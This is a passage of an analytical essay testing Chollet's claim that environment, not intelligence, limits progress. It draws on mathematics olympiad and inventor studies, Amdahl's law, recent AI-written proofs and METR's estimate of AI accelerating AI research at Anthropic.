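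Patel objected that SpaceX still needed two decades of experiments that failed in unexpected ways, and that inventors often stumble on things before anyone understands them, as they did with the steam engine. Alexander replied that lucky discoveries usually go to very smart people who have spent years on something related, so intelligence gets you more "lottery tickets". He also expects AIs to do more of their testing in simulation, perhaps 90% compared with 50% for people now, which would make more of science like Go. But Alexander was defending the scenario as plausible, and gave only about a 20% chance that events would move as fast as it describes.

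### The rounder ball

Chollet has since restated his view without relying on IQ data. Alex Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, a reply dated 10 April 2026, quotes the new version, which Chollet had posted online shortly before. Chollet writes that "Intelligence is a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", and that people are wrong to think of it as something like height, which could increase without limit. He compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than making a tower taller, because once a ball is nearly round, any further improvement is marginal.

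The ratio describes how efficiently a mind turns experience into skill at new tasks. *LLMs won't lead to AGI* quotes an earlier post in which Chollet calls intelligence the ability "to efficiently acquire skills at novel tasks, on the fly". If people are already close to the best possible ratio, no machine can be much more intelligent than we are, whatever people with IQs of 170 achieve. This makes the transfer claim much easier to defend, because the limit would come from the nature of learning, so it would apply to both brains and computers.

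A limit on how efficiently a machine learns from experience doesn't limit how much skill it can gain in total, because it can also have more experience. Suppose people learn at 80% of the best possible efficiency. A perfect machine would then gain only 1.25 times as much skill as people from the same experience. With 1,000 times as much experience, it would gain 1,250 times as much skill, on the simplest assumption that skill grows in proportion to experience. Returns to experience would surely shrink too, but we can't work out how quickly from Chollet's bound.

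Chollet answers that speed, memory and perfect recall are separate from intelligence, and that these advantages of machines are "mostly things humans can also access through externalized cognitive tools". Towell thinks this is the weakest part of the argument. People can hold only about seven items in mind at once, even with a notebook. If you write down 500 variables, you can look up any of them, but you can still only consider how a few of them relate at once. There are about 1.5 quadrillion ways to choose seven variables from 500, and Towell argues that some patterns wouldn't show up in any of those groups because they depend on all the variables together.

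Towell's example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein's shape depends on many parts that all affect one another, and scientists with supercomputers had tried for decades to predict it. Towell thinks AlphaFold succeeded because it could consider the whole network of interactions at once.

Chollet could reply that AlphaFold is itself one of our external tools. But then the tool does the part of the thinking that no person can do or even follow, and a more general tool of this kind would seem to count as a mind that exceeds ours. Towell overstates the limit, since people learn to treat a complicated pattern as a single item, and mathematics often lets us reason about thousands of variables together. He has still found an advantage that a machine could have without being better at learning from few examples.

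Towell also uses the "no free lunch" theorem, which Chollet used in 2017, against the new version of Chollet's argument. If no method is best for all possible problems, people can be nearly optimal only for some range of problems, presumably the ones their ancestors faced. (Aaronson thinks the theorem has very little bearing on the limits of AI, an objection that also applies to Towell's use of it.) Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, point out that talk of intelligence growing exponentially needs a single scale on which to rank minds. If no such scale exists, that undermines both the usual picture of an intelligence explosion and the comparison of intelligence to a ball that is simply more or less round.

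Chollet could be right that there is a bound, but he hasn't shown that we are close to it. In 2017 Yudkowsky criticized this kind of reasoning, which he called "bounded, therefore harmless", by pointing out that a supernova isn't infinitely hot but you still can't survive one. *Why do people think humans are stupid* gives a reason to think we are far from the bound. On an evolutionary timescale, humans built civilizations almost as soon as the smartest of them were able to, so we may have little more than the minimum intelligence needed. The post compares us to the first amphibian that crawled onto a beach, long before any animal was good at living on land.

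Towell accepts that people learn impressively well from few examples, and cites their score of about 85% on Chollet's ARC puzzles, well above the AI scores he had in mind. AI models have since scored high on ARC puzzles too, but they had far more training than a person, so they may not learn as efficiently. The human score doesn't show that people are near the optimum, because a test that people find fairly easy can't measure how much better a learner could be.

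## Is environment or intelligence the bottleneck?

Chollet claims that environment, not brainpower, limits what people and machines can do. To test this on people, researchers need to compare equally able people in different surroundings, and people of different ability in the same surroundings. If Chollet is right, researchers should find large differences only in the first comparison.

### Mathematicians and inventors

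The International Mathematical Olympiad allows both comparisons, because every year high-school students from many countries attempt the same six problems, worth 42 points in total. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) followed all 4,710 people who last competed between 1981 and 2000 and counted their mathematics doctorates, publications and citations.

After controlling for country and year, each extra point was associated with a 1-percentage-point higher chance of a mathematics doctorate, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. Gold medallists were 50 times more likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, than people with doctorates from the top ten mathematics departments. The sample contains only about nine Fields medallists, so this ratio is a rough estimate. As in the studies of precocious youth, ability still made a difference among the very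 best.

Environment made a large difference too. Contestants from low-income countries published 34% fewer papers and received 56% fewer citations than contestants from high-income countries with the same score. Both gaps are about as large as those associated with scoring 13 points lower, which is slightly more than one standard deviation (11 points).

The environment may not explain all of this gap. Contestants from poorer countries may train harder for the competition, or value it more as a way into university than for the mathematics. But the study leaves out people whose environment kept them from competing. High-income countries have about 15% of the world's people and won 64% of the gold medals.

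*Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (Bell, Chetty and colleagues, 2017) matched patent records to tax records for 1.2 million inventors. About 8 in 1,000 children from the richest 1% of families held or had applied for a patent by their early thirties, ten times the rate among children from families with below-median incomes.

"Who Becomes an Inventor in America?" uses the school test scores of about 430,000 New York City children to estimate how much of this kind of gap reflects ability. Among children from the top fifth of families by income, 1.93 per 1,000 became inventors, compared with 0.52 per 1,000 of the rest. If the poorer children had scored as well in mathematics at age eight or nine as the richer ones, their rate would have been 0.96. That is nearly double their actual rate, but still about half the richer children's rate because of other differences between the groups.

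A test at that age misses some talent, so Bell and colleagues also looked for effects that talent can't easily explain. Adults in Boston who grew up in Silicon Valley are unusually likely to hold patents in computing, while those who grew up in Minneapolis, home to many makers of medical devices, are unusually likely to hold patents in that field. Children in the two places are unlikely to be born with such specific differences in talent. The published version, *Who becomes an inventor in America?* (2019), adds that children whose families moved to an inventive area when they were young were more likely to become inventors. Bell and colleagues call people who would have made important inventions with more exposure "lost Einsteins", which is close to Chollet's remark about Einstein remaining a patent clerk.

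The most useful result for judging Chollet's claim is that children with high scores were far more likely to become inventors than children with low scores if their families were richer, but not much more likely if their families were poorer. The poorer children faced the kind of bottleneck Chollet describes, in which extra ability achieves little because opportunity is missing. So the limit differs from person to person, and ability matters a great deal for people with good opportunities. An AI in a leading laboratory, with the best computers and a staff devoted to improving it, is more like the richer children.

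### Brilliance and power

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who questioned Alexander and Kokotajlo, has since made an argument about power that resembles Chollet's. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) writes that if intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals in many areas, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it is skill with abstract ideas, then the most powerful people don't have the most of it, since "the physicists are not running the world". He thinks power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Donald Trump, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate, and that government gives him a lot of authority.

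Patel thinks intelligence has its largest effects through groups. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him, who helped it build a global empire. Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who finds that IQ correlates only modestly with income among individuals but strongly with success among nations. (This evidence is weaker than it looks, because rich nations can afford the schools and health care that raise test scores.) Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in normal capitalist ways, and doubts that a single AI will outthink the world.

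If Patel is right, then Chollet is right that a lone genius, human or artificial, wouldn't take over the world by thinking. But Patel still believes that extra intelligence is useful in our present environment, since his automated firms win because they have so much of it. Designing a better AI also requires only computers and an employer who wants the work done, which AI companies already provide. It doesn't require authority over a country. One reader replied to Patel that thousands of nearly identical copies of an AI could cooperate in ways people can't, and could combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's.

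### Faster brains, same experiments

Chollet applies the bottleneck claim to AI research. In a passage that MIRI quotes, he writes, "Our brains themselves were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process." Yudkowsky responds by imagining AI researchers who could think 1,000 times faster, but who could do no new experiments in physics or biology and whose computers didn't speed up. They would have to choose smaller experiments that finished sooner. He guesses that they might make progress 50 times faster instead of 1,000 times.

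Waiting for computers would then be a real bottleneck, wasting 95% of the extra speed, but the researchers would still do a decade's work in about ten weeks.

We can use Amdahl's law, a formula engineers use for computers with several processors, to work out what this guess assumes. If a share *w* of the work can't go any faster and the rest goes 1,000 times faster, the job takes *w* + (1 − *w*)/1,000 of the original time.

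| Share of the work that can't go faster | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1.05 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 10% | 9.9 times |
| 2% | 48 times |
| 0.1% | 500 times |

Yudkowsky's 50-fold guess corresponds to a share of about 2%. Chollet's claim, as he states it, requires a share close to 100%, which seems unlikely given how much of AI research consists of having ideas and writing code.

The philosopher David Thorstad uses the same arithmetic against an intelligence explosion. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) notes that if nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the rest can't, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Better hardware for AI needs mines, factories and large amounts of energy. He finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight, and if even one didn't, it could hold up the rest.

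Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find over time. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. He doesn't think cleverer researchers can avoid this problem, because the easy discoveries have already been made.

This is a better argument against an explosion than Chollet's, since it doesn't depend on what gifted people achieve. But Thorstad is arguing against the idea that growth would keep accelerating until machines were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants that the shortage of good ideas may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". In one of his own examples, research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, yet chips kept improving at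 the same exponential rate because companies put so much more labour and money into the research. AI systems that do research are another way to add labour.

### Proofs and drug trials

Chollet predicted that an AI with a superhuman brain, in a human body, would probably do no better than "a smart contemporary human". A recent result in mathematics comes close to testing this. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many problems of finding the best arrangement, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, which almost certainly means there is no fast way to do it. Scott Aaronson reported that month in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

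On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. Aaronson describes them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The proofs show that the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers, can't be computed efficiently with additions and multiplications, although the similar-looking determinant can. That month, AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a claim from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers.

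Many very smart people of our time had tried to solve these problems with access to the same published mathematics, but they lacked the right idea. Mathematicians need few experiments, and a program such as Lean can check a finished proof line by line. So intelligence was a bottleneck in mathematics, and machines have eased it.

Chollet could fairly object that nobody has tried his exact experiment, because his imagined AI has one human body, whereas these systems run in data centres and can try many approaches at once. But then his prediction would apply only to a kind of machine that nobody is building, and he would have to give up the broader claim that a better artificial brain would face the same limits as humans.

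Medicine fits Chollet's view better. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, and announced in September 2026 that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large test that usually comes before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. Faster thinking won't shorten the trial, but AI could still save time by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail, since failed trials also take years.

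The proofs support Chollet's view that intelligence is collective. The systems that found them had learned from centuries of human writing, and they depend on chip factories and power stations that thousands of people run. Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Even so, if everyone alive did one calculation per second, 10²⁶ calculations would take about 400 million years.

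Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also writes that better algorithms account for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. That counts against the view that AI progress comes mainly from building more computers. But he calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and researchers need it to find out which algorithms work. The human record made these systems possible, but it doesn't limit them to human level, since every copy of a model starts with what the first one learned.

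### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The bottleneck that matters most for an intelligence explosion is the one in AI research, and outsiders have now tried to measure it. METR, an independent organization that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks AI is responsible for most of the current speed-up, tentatively about 80%, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

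The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but attributes it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

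Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, argues that a doubling of progress implies a much larger speed-up for the researchers. Her reasoning, from Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, goes as follows:

1. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as on algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
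2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour still, perhaps ten times the original amount.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times. People can easily misjudge their own productivity, and Cotra's figure comes from a simple model. But if she is roughly right, Anthropic is running a small version of Yudkowsky's thought experiment, in which researchers work ten times faster and progress doubles.

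Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks METR gives AI too much credit. If AI makes researchers faster, Anthropic has a strong reason to buy more computers for their experiments, and those computers also speed up progress. In his model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Once he includes the extra compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%.

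In the same model, 1,000 times as much labour with no extra compute would make software progress about 45 times faster, which is close to Yudkowsky's guess. But in this model, more thinking can always make up for some missing experiments. Under Amdahl's law, progress would instead hit a ceiling, however fast the researchers think. Nobody knows whether the model or Amdahl's law better describes AI research at such speeds.

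Even by Tadepalli's accounting, AI labour could explain a substantial part of the speed-up. This is good evidence against Chollet's claim that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI, unless the true figure is near the bottom of METR's range.

A single doubling of Anthropic's pace is much weaker evidence for an explosion, because it could be a one-time gain or the first of many. If the pace doubled once and stayed there, the next five years would bring ten years of progress at the old rate. If it started at double the old rate and then doubled again every year, those five years would bring 62. An explosion needs something like the second pattern, in which each improvement in AI speeds up research by more than the growing difficulty slows it down.

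Lorica says that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year. Thorstad objects to this kind of inference when philosophers make it, because we can't tell from a growth rate at one moment whether it will last.

Some improvements to algorithms also help only in very large training runs, so they would be less useful if computing power stopped growing. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, concludes that this makes an explosion driven by software alone less likely, but probably only slightly. The size of the effect depends on how AI companies measure their progress, and he asks them to publish the data that would show how large it is.
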